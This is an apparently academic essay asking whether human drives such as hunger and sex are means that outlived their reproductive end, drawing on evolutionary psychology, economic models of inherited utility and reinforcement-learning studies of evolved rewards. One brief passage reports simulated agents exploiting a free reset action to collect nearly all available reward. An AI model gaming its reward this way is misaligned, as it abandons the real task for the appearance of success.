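# Human drives that persist without reproduction, and whether they model means that outlive their ends

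## What a drive was selected for and what a person wants

People share several lasting motivations, including hunger, sexual desire, the wish for other people's respect, and curiosity. Biologists explain them by natural selection. People who had these motivations left more descendants than people who lacked them, and the descendants inherited them. Many people now act on the same motivations without leaving descendants, often by choice. Hunger and desire may therefore be means that have outlived their end, since they were ways of reproducing and have continued without it. But this description does not distinguish between two meanings of "end", which can be what a motivation was selected for or what a person wants.

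A woman of forty who has never wanted children might enjoy sex and use contraception, like to eat well, and care a good deal about what her colleagues think of her work. She might also know roughly why human beings have such appetites and not be troubled by it. She has no reason to be troubled, because she is neither confused nor inconsistent. She does not believe that sex on the pill will give her children, and she has no aim of having descendants for her other aims to conflict with.

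An organism's genetic fitness is the expected contribution of its heritable traits to later generations. *Inclusive* fitness also counts effects on relatives, who carry many of the same genes. The definition uses expected contribution because luck has a large effect on who has children. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as a property of a design: the average number of offspring produced by animals built in a certain way, not the number that one of them happens to have. A drive is a standing motivation, such as hunger or curiosity, to seek a kind of object or activity. Its selected function is the effect for which selection favoured it, whether or not the organism knows of that effect. Conception is at least a large part of the selected function of sexual desire.

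Describing the woman's wants, rather than how she came to have them, requires other terms. A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something she wants because she believes it leads to something else she wants, as when she goes to bed early because she has an interview the next morning. Instrumental goals sometimes harden, meaning that an agent keeps pursuing them even when they no longer serve the end for which she adopted them. A man who saved for his old age has a hardened instrumental goal if, at eighty-five, he has more than he can use and still cannot bear to spend it. His original end, a comfortable retirement, was a represented end, meaning that it figured in his own thoughts and plans. An outcome that only explains how an agent came to be built is not represented, and it is an "end" only in a loose sense.

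The woman's sexual desire was selected because it led to conception, which is compatible with the fact that she wants sex for its own sake. It remains open whether she and the old saver have anything in common except that both carry on.

### "How come?" and "what for?"

Biologists have a standard way of keeping the two sets of facts apart. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) observed that some of his colleagues ask "How?" and others ask "Why?". He warned that "why" can mislead because it can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", and evolutionists mean "how come?". His example was a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire that set off south on the night of 25 August. One cause is that the warbler eats insects and would starve if it stayed the winter. Another is that it has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to the right signals,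 which Mayr described in a later interview as a fall in temperature or a change in the length of the day.

*Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) gives the definitions that most biologists now take from Mayr. A proximate cause is an immediate, mechanical influence on a trait, such as the effect of day length on a hormone in a bird's brain. An ultimate cause is historical and explains why the organism has this trait and not another, often by natural selection. The terms are older than Mayr's article, and according to the biologist Walter Bock, Mayr took them from a 1938 discussion. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen made finer distinctions, asking of any behaviour what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival and how it evolved. Under either scheme the different kinds of explanation are compatible,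 so hormones and the risk of winter starvation can both explain why a warbler migrates.

The warbler's wants, if it has any, belong to the proximate explanation of its behaviour. A bird hatched that summer has never seen a January, so the thought of starving in one is unlikely to be what motivates it. The same distinction applies to people. "Selection favoured sexual desire because it led to descendants" is an ultimate explanation. It does not follow that a person wants sex in order to have descendants, which is a claim about what is in her head. Selection retains whatever mechanism produced the right behaviour often enough in past conditions, and that mechanism need not contain any idea of the result. Richard Dawkins, in a reply that Irons and Cronk repeat in *Two Decades of a New Paradigm*, gave the example of a snail, which grows its shell in a logarithmic spiral without using log tables.

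Laland and colleagues think the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes works well for migration, because birds don't affect the seasons, but badly where organisms alter the selection pressures that act on them. A peacock's tail evolved because peahens preferred such tails. The ultimate explanation therefore includes a proximate fact about peahens, their preference, which was itself evolving. Human farming and city life have likewise changed which genes do well. This is a serious objection to the idea that biologists can study evolution and ignore development and behaviour. But it doesn't improve the inference about the woman, because a peahen's preference can be part of the reason peacocks have long tails even if she doesn't want long-tailed descendants.

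### The quarrel over present behaviour

People could still behave so as to have as many descendants as they can, whatever their motives, and in the 1970s and 1980s a number of anthropologists expected something like this. William Irons asked whether the social behaviour of the Yomut Turkmen of Iran was biologically adaptive. He predicted that the goals a culture sets, to the extent that people actually pursue them, would promote reproductive success, and that culturally successful people would have more children.

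Turke and Betzig (1985), in *Those Who Can Do*, tested the prediction on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll of about half a square mile with 446 inhabitants. They estimated how many children men would have over a lifetime by adding up the average number of births in each five-year age band, using all living men aged sixteen or over. The estimate was 7.99 children for men who drew a salary or once had, and 4.05 for men with neither a salary nor a chiefly position. The seven male chiefs did not fit the pattern, averaging an estimated 3.30 children against 5.35 for all men. Turke and Betzig suspected that venereal disease had left some of the chiefs sterile, and calculated that the chiefs' figure would rise to 6.0 without the suspected cases.

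The gap between salaried men and the rest is large, even allowing for the small numbers, but it is very weak evidence about motives. A man could have wanted tinned food, a kerosene stove and the good opinion of his neighbours, and given no thought to the size of his family. He could still have had the same eight children, because his wife and children would have eaten better and he would have found it easier to marry young.

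The zoologist Richard Alexander stated the position more carefully in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990). He argued that selection acts on the mechanisms underlying behaviour only through their effects on behaviour, so researchers have to study behaviour first and infer the mechanisms afterwards. He did not suppose that people think about fitness. They may seek something several steps removed from it, such as reputation, which may go with power, which may go with wealth, which may go with the resources for raising children. A person might seek reputation and vehemently deny any interest in the resources for raising children. Alexander expected such chains to hold up fairly well even now, because he thought that the main selective environment of the human mind was other people, and that this environment had changed less since the Pleistocene than others assumed.

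Irons and Cronk report that, by one count, 188 studies had tested an evolutionary hypothesis about social behaviour against figures from a traditional society by 1988. More cautiously than Turke and Betzig, they expect people to follow strategies that would enhance inclusive fitness in environments *similar to those of past human evolution*. With that qualification, they concede much of what the critics wanted.

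The critics formed a group at the University of California, where the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby joined Symons, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evolutionary Psychology*. Symons complained that his opponents had confused adaptation with adaptiveness. A trait is an adaptation if selection favoured it in the past for some effect, and it is adaptive if it raises reproduction now. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone today. Fever may well be one too, even though feverish people might on average have fewer children than people who never caught the infection.

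He also denied that the mind has any general drive to reproduce. A rule such as "have as many surviving offspring as you can" would be like a chess program that consisted only of the instruction to win, with no way to choose moves. (There are formal models of why selection builds narrower wants instead.) He also pointed to the well-known fact that people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could. They know they could have more, because they see couples of ordinary means with very large families, but they choose not to copy them.

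Symons discusses smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently encountered tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk home the same day, for a supply that lasted twelve hours. The habit ruined their health and kept the men poor, which made it harder for them to find wives. Symons explained it by the drugs' effect on brain mechanisms that had evolved without them, whereas a researcher who assumes that behaviour must be adaptive would have to look for a hidden benefit. For Symons, the interesting question was which mechanisms the drugs act on.

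Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, turned this into a general argument about causes. If a present behaviour raises fitness, either that is a coincidence or something in the organism causes it. Selection must have put that mechanism there in the past, under past conditions, so present benefits cannot explain its design. When people still behave adaptively, it is because the present happens to resemble the past in the ways the mechanism depends on. Tooby and Cosmides thought researchers missed this because they spoke of reproduction as the "goal" of evolution and then treated it as the goal of the organism.

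One example comes from the Israeli kibbutz, where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from infancy and as adults took no sexual interest in one another. The likely mechanism treats a shared early childhood as a sign of kinship and dampens desire. That sign was reliable among hunter-gatherers but wrong on the kibbutz, where the mechanism still operated even though the people concerned presumably knew they were not siblings. Such a difference between the environment in which selection favoured a trait and the present one is called a mismatch.

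Tooby and Cosmides quote an objection from Austin Hughes, who thought it methodologically weak to explain present behaviour by past advantages, because only the present consequences can be measured. Alexander similarly complained that Symons demanded studies of mechanisms but had not described one in detail. Both have a point about evidence, since it is easy to invent a Pleistocene benefit for almost anything. But the difficulty of observing a cause does not justify substituting something else for it, and the causal account that Symons and his allies give seems to me to have no serious rival.

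They did not conclude that modern people always behave maladaptively. Symons repeats Tooby's remark that humans cannot have been doing too badly since the invention of farming, because there are so many more of them than before. The two camps disagreed about whether people's behaviour closely tracks fitness, but neither thought that people consciously aim at it.

### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides's best-known statement of their view dates from 1992: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation-executer runs the mechanisms that selection gave it and does not calculate how to maximise fitness. If a woman called Susan salts her eggs, to use their example, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes her like salt, and how that mechanism fitted the body's need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene.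 Someone who thinks of her as a fitness-maximiser would ask how the salt increases her fitness. Some of the mechanisms do direct behaviour towards goals, such as keeping warm or protecting an infant, but not towards maximising fitness itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, on the site Read the Sequences, restates the idea with the example of taste buds. They once directed people to scarce sugar and fat, and now direct them to ice cream, even though calories are plentiful and often harmful. He adds that a screwdriver does not reshape itself to fit a different screw just because its designer meant it to turn screws.

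The woman of forty fits this account easily. Her drives work as usual in a world that has contraception. The account does not yet settle whether her drives are like means that have lost their end, because an old saver who keeps saving could also be described as running a mechanism he happens to have.

### Taking the end away

To find out whether somebody pursues one thing for the sake of another, we can remove the end, or break its link to the pursuit, and see whether the pursuit stops. This is the end-withdrawal test. If a man walking quickly to the station learns that his train is cancelled and turns round, the walk was a means to catching the train. He has to believe the news, and he may need a little time, since people carry on for a while out of habit. Psychologists run a laboratory version with animals by spoiling a food that the animal has learned to work for.

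If he keeps walking, the result is harder to interpret. He may also have wanted the exercise, he may have liked walking for its own sake from the beginning, or he may have started years ago only to catch trains and since come to want it regardless. Only in the last case has an instrumental goal become something he wants for itself, and the test alone cannot distinguish that case from the others. Doing so also requires knowing whether he once walked because he wanted to catch trains.

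Contraception breaks the link between sex and conception, and the people who use it know this and still want sex. This looks like a very large test of what happens to a means when its end is withdrawn. But the woman of forty never held conception as an end. Contraception removed the selected function of her desire, and it is not obvious that this is the same kind of event as removing an end. If a drive that has lost its selected function does show what a means does when its end is gone, ordinary human life holds a great deal of evidence about agents that lose their final ends. Otherwise, it is evidence about how a want can go on working when it no longer brings about the effect for which selection favoured it.

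## Why selection builds wants for food and sex and not only for descendants

People want food and sex even when neither helps them have descendants. If only descendants count in natural selection, the obvious design for an intelligent organism would seem to be one that wants only descendants. It would eat because starving animals have few young, and have sex only when offspring were likely. Symons's comparison with a chess program suggests roughly why people are not like this, and a few economists have explained it more exactly. Economics usually takes people's wants as given, but these economists wanted to know where the wants come from.

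Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, asked why selection does not give people only a wish for descendants and leave them to work out whether steak or salad serves it better. They answered that this would be the best design for a creature that fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world, but that any other creature does better if it also likes steak.

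### Liking food as a correction

Their model contains one decision. An animal meets an option, such as a chance to eat, and accepts or rejects it. If it accepts, it succeeds with probability *p*, where success means something like living long enough to reproduce. If it rejects, it succeeds with probability *q*. Both numbers vary between occasions, because a jealous rival may be guarding the food, and going without is riskier in a drought. The true benefit of accepting is

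Δ = *p* − *q*,

and the animal would do best by accepting whenever Δ is above zero.

The animal cannot observe *p* or *q*. It receives a noisy signal about each and must use the same inherited rule to turn every signal into an estimate. The estimate of *p* minus the estimate of *q* is δ, the benefit the animal expects from accepting.

The last ingredient is utility, the economists' number for how much an agent values something. Success is worth 1 to the animal, failure is worth 0, and the act of accepting is worth *y* whatever comes of it. If *y* is above zero, the animal likes eating for its own sake. Accepting offers it *y* plus its estimate of *p*, and rejecting offers its estimate of *q*, so it accepts if

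*y* + δ > 0.

Selection can act on *y*, because animals differ in how much they like food and some of them do better than others. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best value satisfies

E{Δ | δ = −*y*} = 0.

The left-hand side is the average true benefit of accepting when the animal, after counting its liking for food, is indifferent between accepting and refusing. If that average were above zero, the animal would do better to accept in these cases, and a slightly stronger liking would make it do so. If the average were below zero, it would do better to refuse, and a slightly weaker liking would make it do so.

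An animal with *y* = 0 is undecided when it believes that accepting and rejecting offer the same chance. It needs no liking for food if the chances are in fact equal, on average, whenever it believes they are. An animal that processes its information flawlessly always meets this condition. One that judges poorly could meet it by luck, if its errors cancelled out in the close cases. But they would have to cancel out in every kind of situation the animal faced, so in a varied world only an animal that processes its information flawlessly can do without a liking for food.

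General cleverness does not remove the problem. In one example, the animal sees *p* exactly, and *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of success without the food is always one in three, but the animal's only signal of this chance is a random number between 0 and 1. When its two estimates agree, *p* is a half on average, so accepting is better by a sixth. The best *y* is a third. Reading the signals differently could bring the best *y* down to zero for one particular value of *q*, but not for the whole range of values the animal might meet.

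An animal can even be right on average about both options and still need a correction. Samuelson and Swinkels give a case where eating and not eating each succeed a quarter of the time and the animal's estimates for each average a quarter, yet the best *y* is negative. This is because a small change in the animal's tastes alters what it does only when the two options seem close, and in those cases its estimates are misleading.

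The strength of a want need not match the importance of the thing wanted, because a want makes up for an error and is not needed where there is no error. If people like sex and know that courtship leads to it, selection will not favor a separate taste for courtship, however important courtship is. The results of sex are harder to work out. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time, with large differences by age and health. At that rate, a couple would need about thirty-five encounters for an even chance of one birth, and the nine-month delay would make the connection harder to learn. The two economists infer from people's desire for sex that people are better at finding out how to get it than at predicting its results.

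Selection might instead have improved the beliefs, but that would have been much harder. Some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, and selection can favour the right amount of liking however complicated the route from carrots to offspring. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on each part of the body would require a great many changes to the brain. People seem to have some inborn knowledge of basic grammar, which can be described in a couple of dozen pages, but a summary of what is known about nutrition would take thousands. An individual could not learn all of it in time either. For example, someone who has lived through thirty good harvests has learned very little about the chance of famine next year.

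### A want that survives correct belief

The model also has implications for what happens when the error goes away, which are easier to see in a constructed example simpler than any in the article. Suppose that an animal always underrates the benefit of eating by 0.10, so that δ = Δ − 0.10. Without a liking for food, it would eat only when the true benefit exceeded 0.10, and would miss many meals that it needed. With a liking of *y* = 0.10, the sum *y* + δ equals Δ, so the animal eats whenever eating helps and only then.

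Then it learns the true odds. Its estimate δ now equals Δ, but its liking for food is still 0.10, so it eats whenever Δ is above −0.10.

| True benefit of eating (Δ) | Underrates eating, no liking for food | Underrates eating, liking of 0.10 | Knows the true odds, liking of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.15 | eats | eats | eats |
| +0.05 | refuses | eats | eats |
| −0.05 | refuses | refuses | **eats** |
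| −0.15 | refuses | refuses | refuses |

A meal might lower the animal's chance of success from 0.75 to 0.70. When the animal was ignorant, it thought the meal would lower its chance by 0.15, so it didn't eat, because it valued the meal itself at only 0.10. Now it knows that the loss is only 0.05, so it eats. More teaching would not help, because the animal already knows everything that bears on the decision. It isn't confused or weak-willed either. Eating is a sensible choice given how much it values the meal, but it reduces the animal's fitness.

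The example is simplified because the error never varies. Real errors vary, and an animal that learned the true odds would also stop making mistakes that its liking for food had never corrected, so it might gain on balance. But the liking would remain and push it towards some harmful meals until selection reduced the liking over many generations.

To apply the end-withdrawal test to the model, suppose that eating stops making any difference to success and that the animal knows this. Its instrumental reason for eating, δ, falls to zero, but it keeps eating because *y* is above zero. The animal liked food all along, in addition to having the instrumental reason, and never adopted that liking as a way of getting anything, although it now looks like a creature whose means has outlived its end.

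In some cases selection may favour a want because it does not depend on what its owner believes. Samuelson and Swinkels compare snakes with mushrooms. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal bite and otherwise has no noticeable effect, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills two people in a thousand and makes the rest very ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but someone who wrongly thinks it is safe will probably find out by getting sick. Someone who makes the same mistake about the swamp will keep crossing it, with growing confidence, until a snake bites him. A fear that faded as he became more confident would not protect him. People stay afraid even after hearing that a particular snake is harmless, and few people are afraid of mushrooms.

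The same reasoning explains wants that depend on what is in sight. A hunter may have good evidence that today's hunt is too dangerous, so selection can leave that decision to his judgment. He has much worse evidence that he can safely skip a meal, since famines are rare and hard to foresee. It therefore makes sense for selection to make him want a steak in front of him more than one he would have to hunt. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why people put the cashews back in the pantry, and suggest that getting carried away during sex may be a similar case. They think people should resist such desires where the world has clearly changed, for example now that putting on twenty pounds of fat before winter is no longer wise.

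### Too few children to learn from

Robson (2001) argued in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that an animal unable to work out the value of food could not reliably learn it by trying different ways of living and noticing which produced more young. An individual has only a handful of offspring in its life. If it judged its choices by counting offspring, it would often draw the wrong conclusion, and it would have little time left to act on the right one.

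Robson and Robalino (2025) give a minimal example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An individual tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. It picks A outright with probability 4/9 and by coin toss with probability 2/9, so it commits to the worse option one time in three. A rival with an inborn preference for A never makes this mistake. The rival averages 5/3 offspring from its choice, compared with 14/9 for the individual that experiments. On these figures, the rival's line would be about twice as numerous after ten generations.

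The rival knows nothing that the experimenter doesn't. It likes A because many of its ancestors happened to like A and did well. Robson (2001) proved a more general version in his second article of that year, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* His individuals choose repeatedly between gambles whose odds they do not know. If they value the results according to the rate at which those results produce expected offspring, a simple rule of thumb lets them adapt to any odds without beliefs about probability. He also proved the converse, that any rule which does equally well for all odds must amount to having that utility function.

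Robson returns to chess to explain why selection can build wants for things several steps removed from offspring. The program Deep Blue could not search to the end of the game, so it looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting position by the pieces left and where they stood. A programmer can derive such scores from the records of many complete games. A queen is valuable in chess only as a way of winning, but a program that can't search to the end of the game has to give it a value of its own.

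Likes and dislikes can also be simpler to encode than fixed responses. An organism that had to choose between any two of a hundred foods could carry a separate instruction for each of the 4,950 pairs, or it could carry a hundred values and choose the food with the higher one. This is a reason to have likes and dislikes of some kind, even for an animal with excellent judgement.

### Inherited advice

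Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft, describe the same division of labour from another angle. Ancestral history contains information about what has usually been good for people, such as fatty food. The individual has information about the here and now, such as where the food is. Rayo and Robson look for a utility function that makes the individual choose as well as someone who had both kinds of information, although it has only its own. Their main theorem says that under certain conditions a function of this form will do:

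*U* = *y* + α(*x*, *s*).

In this model, *x* is the individual's action, *s* is ancestral information, and α is the value the individual places on the action itself. The letter *y* now stands for offspring, adjusted for quality, instead of the pleasure of eating, which it stood for in the earlier model.

In their simplest example, fitness falls with the square of the distance between the individual's choice and the ideal one. Suppose that ancestral experience points to an ideal of 10, that the individual's own observations point to 20, and that the ancestral evidence is four times as precise. The best choice is the weighted average, 12. The individual will choose 12 if it values offspring and also dislikes straying from 10, with a weight of four on the squared distance. It doesn't have to know why it prefers to stay near 10. Rayo and Robson cite a finding that may be a real case, that potential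 mates with compatible immune systems appear to smell good. The smell can guide a choice even though nobody is born knowing about immune systems.

If this individual learned about its ancestors, it would know both facts and correctly calculate that 12 was best for its offspring. But it would still be attracted to 10, which would lower its choice to 10.4. The ancestral information would count twice, once as a belief and once as a want. The informed animal in the earlier model eats an extra meal for the same reason.

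A want competes more strongly with the individual's own judgement when it reflects better information than the individual has. Rayo and Robson describe a hike across Baffin Island, where the dangers are polar bears and rivers. Rivers are the greater danger because there are so many of them, yet hikers worry more about bears. There are few good reasons to approach a large animal with fangs, whatever the local circumstances, but many to cross a river.

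In both models, though, the agent still values the final result. The animal that likes eating also gives success a value of 1, and Samuelson and Swinkels note that a value of zero or less would strictly lower its fitness. Rayo and Robson's individual wants both offspring and food. The models therefore explain why a creature that cares about descendants should care about other things too. They do not show that the creature's mind must lack any representation of fitness, and they do not by themselves predict the woman of forty, who does not want children at all.

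Two remarks by Rayo and Robson narrow the gap somewhat. First, if ancestral information were infinitely more precise than the individual's, the best utility function would give offspring no weight, and the individual would follow only its tastes. Second, the division into *y* and α is not unique. Since offspring depend on the action and the circumstances, one could rewrite the function in terms of those two alone, and the individual would make the same choices. An individual could therefore behave as the theorem requires without ever thinking about children. Whether real people do think about them is a question about psychology that can't be settled from the formula.

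Robson's argument about small numbers goes further towards explaining her. If offspring are a poor guide to action, a creature loses less by ignoring them, provided that its other wants reliably lead to offspring anyway. The want for sex presumably did so before contraception. Rayo and Robson mention contraception as one of the changes that may have left the arrangement no longer the best for fitness, but they expect people to keep the inherited utility functions.

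### Searching for the best reward

The economists' results are theorems about simple, idealized decisions. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto tried something closer to an experiment. They used reinforcement learning, in which a simulated agent learns by trial and error to obtain as much reward as it can. The reward function assigns a number to each state or event, and whoever sets up the simulation normally writes it. They instead asked which reward function would make the agent fittest.

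Their definition has four ingredients: a learning agent, a set of reward functions that it might have, a range of environments that it might be born into, and a fitness function *F* that scores a whole lifetime. Put the agent with reward function *r* into an environment, let it learn and act, and call the resulting history *h*. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average score,

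*r*\* = arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)],

where the average runs over environments and over the accidents of each life. The agent never receives *F*. It learns only from *r*, much as people learn from pleasure and pain without any reading of their genetic fitness.

The first test took place in a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners differed between environments. Eating relieved an agent's hunger for one time step. After drinking, an agent had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Fitness rose by one for every step without hunger. Drinking did not directly increase fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat.

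Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each a different set of values for the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and gave the agents lives of 75,000 steps. The best one had these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent spends nearly all its time in the top row, where being thirsty lowers its reward by an extra 0.04. Fitness peaked at exactly that penalty. The reward functions based on fitness alone did not depend on thirst, and every reward function that beat the best of them included some penalty for being thirsty and hungry at once. But some agents wanted water too much. They were free of thirst far more of the time than the fittest agents, but were less fit because they spent too little time eating.

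An agent with the fitness-based reward could have learned for itself that drinking makes eating possible, but this takes time, and each new agent would have to learn it again. Water matters in all the environments, so the penalty for thirst can build that in from the start. The agent still has to learn where the water is, because that differs between environments.

In the second world, two of the corners held boxes. Food in a closed box escaped soon after the agent opened it, so the agent had to eat at the next step, while the box was half open. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions this time. In one version of the experiment, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could gain fitness in the first half of its life. Even so, the best reward function penalized a hungry agent less for a half-open box (−0.01) than for other states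 (−0.05). Agents with this reward ran between the empty boxes opening them, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning about boxes when the food appeared. In the version where food was present from the start, the best function gave a half-open box a positive value.

In a longer 2010 article, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain why a temporary encouragement would not have worked as well. Engineers sometimes add "shaping rewards", which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the end, and whose influence disappears as the agent learns. A shaping reward for opening boxes could have worn off before there was any food in them. The reward that the search found lasts for life, so an agent would also go on finding half-open boxes attractive if the food later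 ran out for good, because its reward for opening them does not depend on food.

The article also describes an experiment in which the fitness-based reward fails almost completely. A simulated bird hunts for a worm at the end of one of three short corridors. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird can't see it without going there. The bird plans well, but it wrongly assumes that its present position and state tell it everything it needs, so it keeps expecting food where it has found food before. Over 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating ate 1.086 worms on average, while birds that moved at random ate 60.51. Birds with the best reward function ate 408.70. It combined a reward for eating with a much more heavily weighted one for doing things the bird had not done lately.

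The bird's taste for novelty makes up for an error, as in the economists' model. It gets the bird out of the corridor even though its beliefs about worms stay wrong throughout. Singh and colleagues cite Samuelson and Swinkels on this point. They also accept the other half of the result, that a simple reward for fitness would be enough if the world stayed the same, there were enough time, and the learning method were sure to find the best behaviour.

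They also conclude that no sharp line separates wants such as hunger from wants such as playfulness. Sex is more closely connected with reproductive success than childhood play is, but both of them only predict it. (What experiments on people and animals show about curiosity is a separate matter.)

The fitness-based rewards were among the candidates in these experiments, so the winner was guaranteed to do at least as well as they did. The informative results are the size of its advantage and what it rewarded. But the researchers had already limited the reward functions to thirst, the state of the boxes and the time since an action was last tried, and the search only set their weights. The experiments therefore show that a want for opening boxes would be useful, but not how one might first arise.

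### Rewards that evolve by birth and death

Other researchers have let the evaluation evolve in a population. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes the earliest of the well-known simulations. Each agent inherited two neural networks, one that chose its actions and another that evaluated the results and trained the first. The evaluating network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these determined whether the agent reproduced or died, so evaluating the results was fairly easy.

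Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, studied a harder case. Their worlds had sixteen states and four actions, and an agent's input did not indicate which features mattered for fitness. In one world, each state was a string of four binary digits and each action flipped one of them. States with exactly two ones raised fitness, and states with three or four lowered it. In some of the simulations, the agents evolved evaluations good enough to guide learning. These evaluations were fairly accurate but contained systematic distortions, which often made behaviour *more* adaptive, for example by making important features of the world easier to learn.

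They also argue that an animal that learns must have some wants it did not learn. Learning changes behaviour towards whatever the animal evaluates as good. If the animal had learned that evaluation too, an earlier evaluation must have guided the learning, and so on backwards, so at least one evaluation has to be inborn.

In all this work except Ackley and Littman's, the researchers specified a fitness score. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, also did not use one. Their agents moved about a flat arena, gained energy by eating and lost it by moving and by staying alive. Agents with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. A child inherited its parent's reward function with small random changes, but none of what its parent had learned. The reward had only two terms, one for food eaten and one for the effort of moving, and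 both started close to zero.

After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, almost all the agents in each of five runs had a positive reward for food, mostly above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. The reward for movement varied between runs. In three it was slightly negative, like fatigue, which saves energy. In the other two it was strongly positive, so the agents enjoyed exertion for its own sake even though it used up their energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that this helps newborns, who have to move before they can discover food, but hinders adults who already know how to forage. A want that suited one stage of life would then persist into another. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies evolutionary search to the related problem of how the balance between exploratory and task rewards should change during training.

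The effect was weaker when food was plentiful. In a smaller arena, where agents came across food easily, the reward for it stayed slightly positive and rarely grew large. These agents found enough to eat without a strong appetite, so selection barely favored having one.

These agents reproduced but had no want that referred to reproduction, which makes them closer than the economists' models to what Tooby and Cosmides meant by an adaptation-executer. But the researchers had left offspring out of the reward function, so a want for offspring could not evolve. The simulation therefore shows that a population can get by without such a want, but not that the want would lose in competition with hunger. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes the opposite design, with rewards that count the living copies of an agent's genes and give partial credit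 for relatives based on genetic similarity. A contest between the two kinds of agents, under realistic limits on what they could learn in a lifetime, would be a better test than either design alone.

### What the models leave out

All of these models assume that an organism has something like a single number it tries to increase. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nature defines no reward function for organisms, and that evolution must have produced some kind of preferences in another way. The reward function in a simulation summarizes those preferences, but real preferences may not combine into a single number. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) argued that Robson's accounts ignore distinctions drawn by other evolutionary theorists, and that taking them seriously gives a somewhat different picture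 of human behaviour.

The economists also calculate which utility function would be best and assume that selection arrives at something close to it. Samuelson and Swinkels defend this assumption by pointing out that each step requires only a small change, such as a slightly stronger or weaker liking for steak. That is plausible for food, which animals have always eaten. It is less plausible for wants that arose recently or that depend on what others want. The foraging agents of Singh and colleagues live alone, so their model leaves out social wants such as the desire to impress others.

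Sex is also missing from the simulations. The agents of Kanagawa and Doya reproduce without partners, and those of Singh and colleagues do not reproduce at all. Their fitness is the number of meals they eat. Singh and colleagues say they could just as well have counted acts of procreation, which is true mathematically. But a hungry animal feels better soon after eating, whereas sex usually produces no child, and when it does, the child arrives months later. If anything, this delay and uncertainty make the case for a separate want stronger for sex than for food. This is still an extrapolation, since nobody in this literature has run the experiment.

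Most of the simulations also lack anything like contraception, a way of getting the reward without the effect for which the reward was selected. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) comes close to including one. It took intrinsic rewards that a search had found and gave the agents an extra action, a free reset. With one of the rewards, learning collapsed, and the agents kept using the reset and collected nearly all the reward an episode could provide.

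## Hunger when food is plentiful and appetite can be switched off

The simulated foragers inherited their appetite as a single number, the reward for each piece of food. Human appetite depends on many signals, some about the body's energy stores and some about the food available. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, an empty stomach releases ghrelin, and the gut releases several other hormones after a meal. Many of these hormones act on the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* describes two groups of neurons there, one that stimulates feeding and one that suppresses it. Leptin inhibits the first group. Receptors in the mouth, stomach and bowel also signal the taste, texture and volume of a meal, according to the review *Obesity*.

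People also eat when they don't need food, because eating is pleasant. *The Ghrelin-LEAP2 System in Obesity and Diabetes* notes that people seldom start a meal only because they are short of energy. Habit, mood and the sight or smell of food also matter a great deal, and ghrelin affects eating for pleasure as well as eating to meet a need.

Al-Shawaf (2016), in *The evolutionary psychology of hunger*, treats hunger as a mechanism that coordinates perception, attention and memory to get food. Hungry people find food smells more pleasant, but not other smells. Doubtful food disgusts them less, but open sores disgust them just as much. In one experiment, ten hungry people remembered food better than other things by more than 20 per cent, and all ten lost this advantage after eating. Al-Shawaf also predicts that strong hunger will temporarily suppress interest in sex and status.

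None of these signals carries information about descendants. Leptin varies with body fat and ghrelin with meals, and eating has much the same effect on the hypothalamus whether or not a person has children.

### From eating to survival, and from survival to children

Eating contributes to fitness in two steps. Food keeps people alive, and people who stay alive can have children and look after them. The woman of forty who never wanted children takes only the first step, but having no children doesn't weaken her hunger. Even if she felt no hunger, she would have good reasons to eat, because she can't do her job, see her friends or enjoy sex if she starves.

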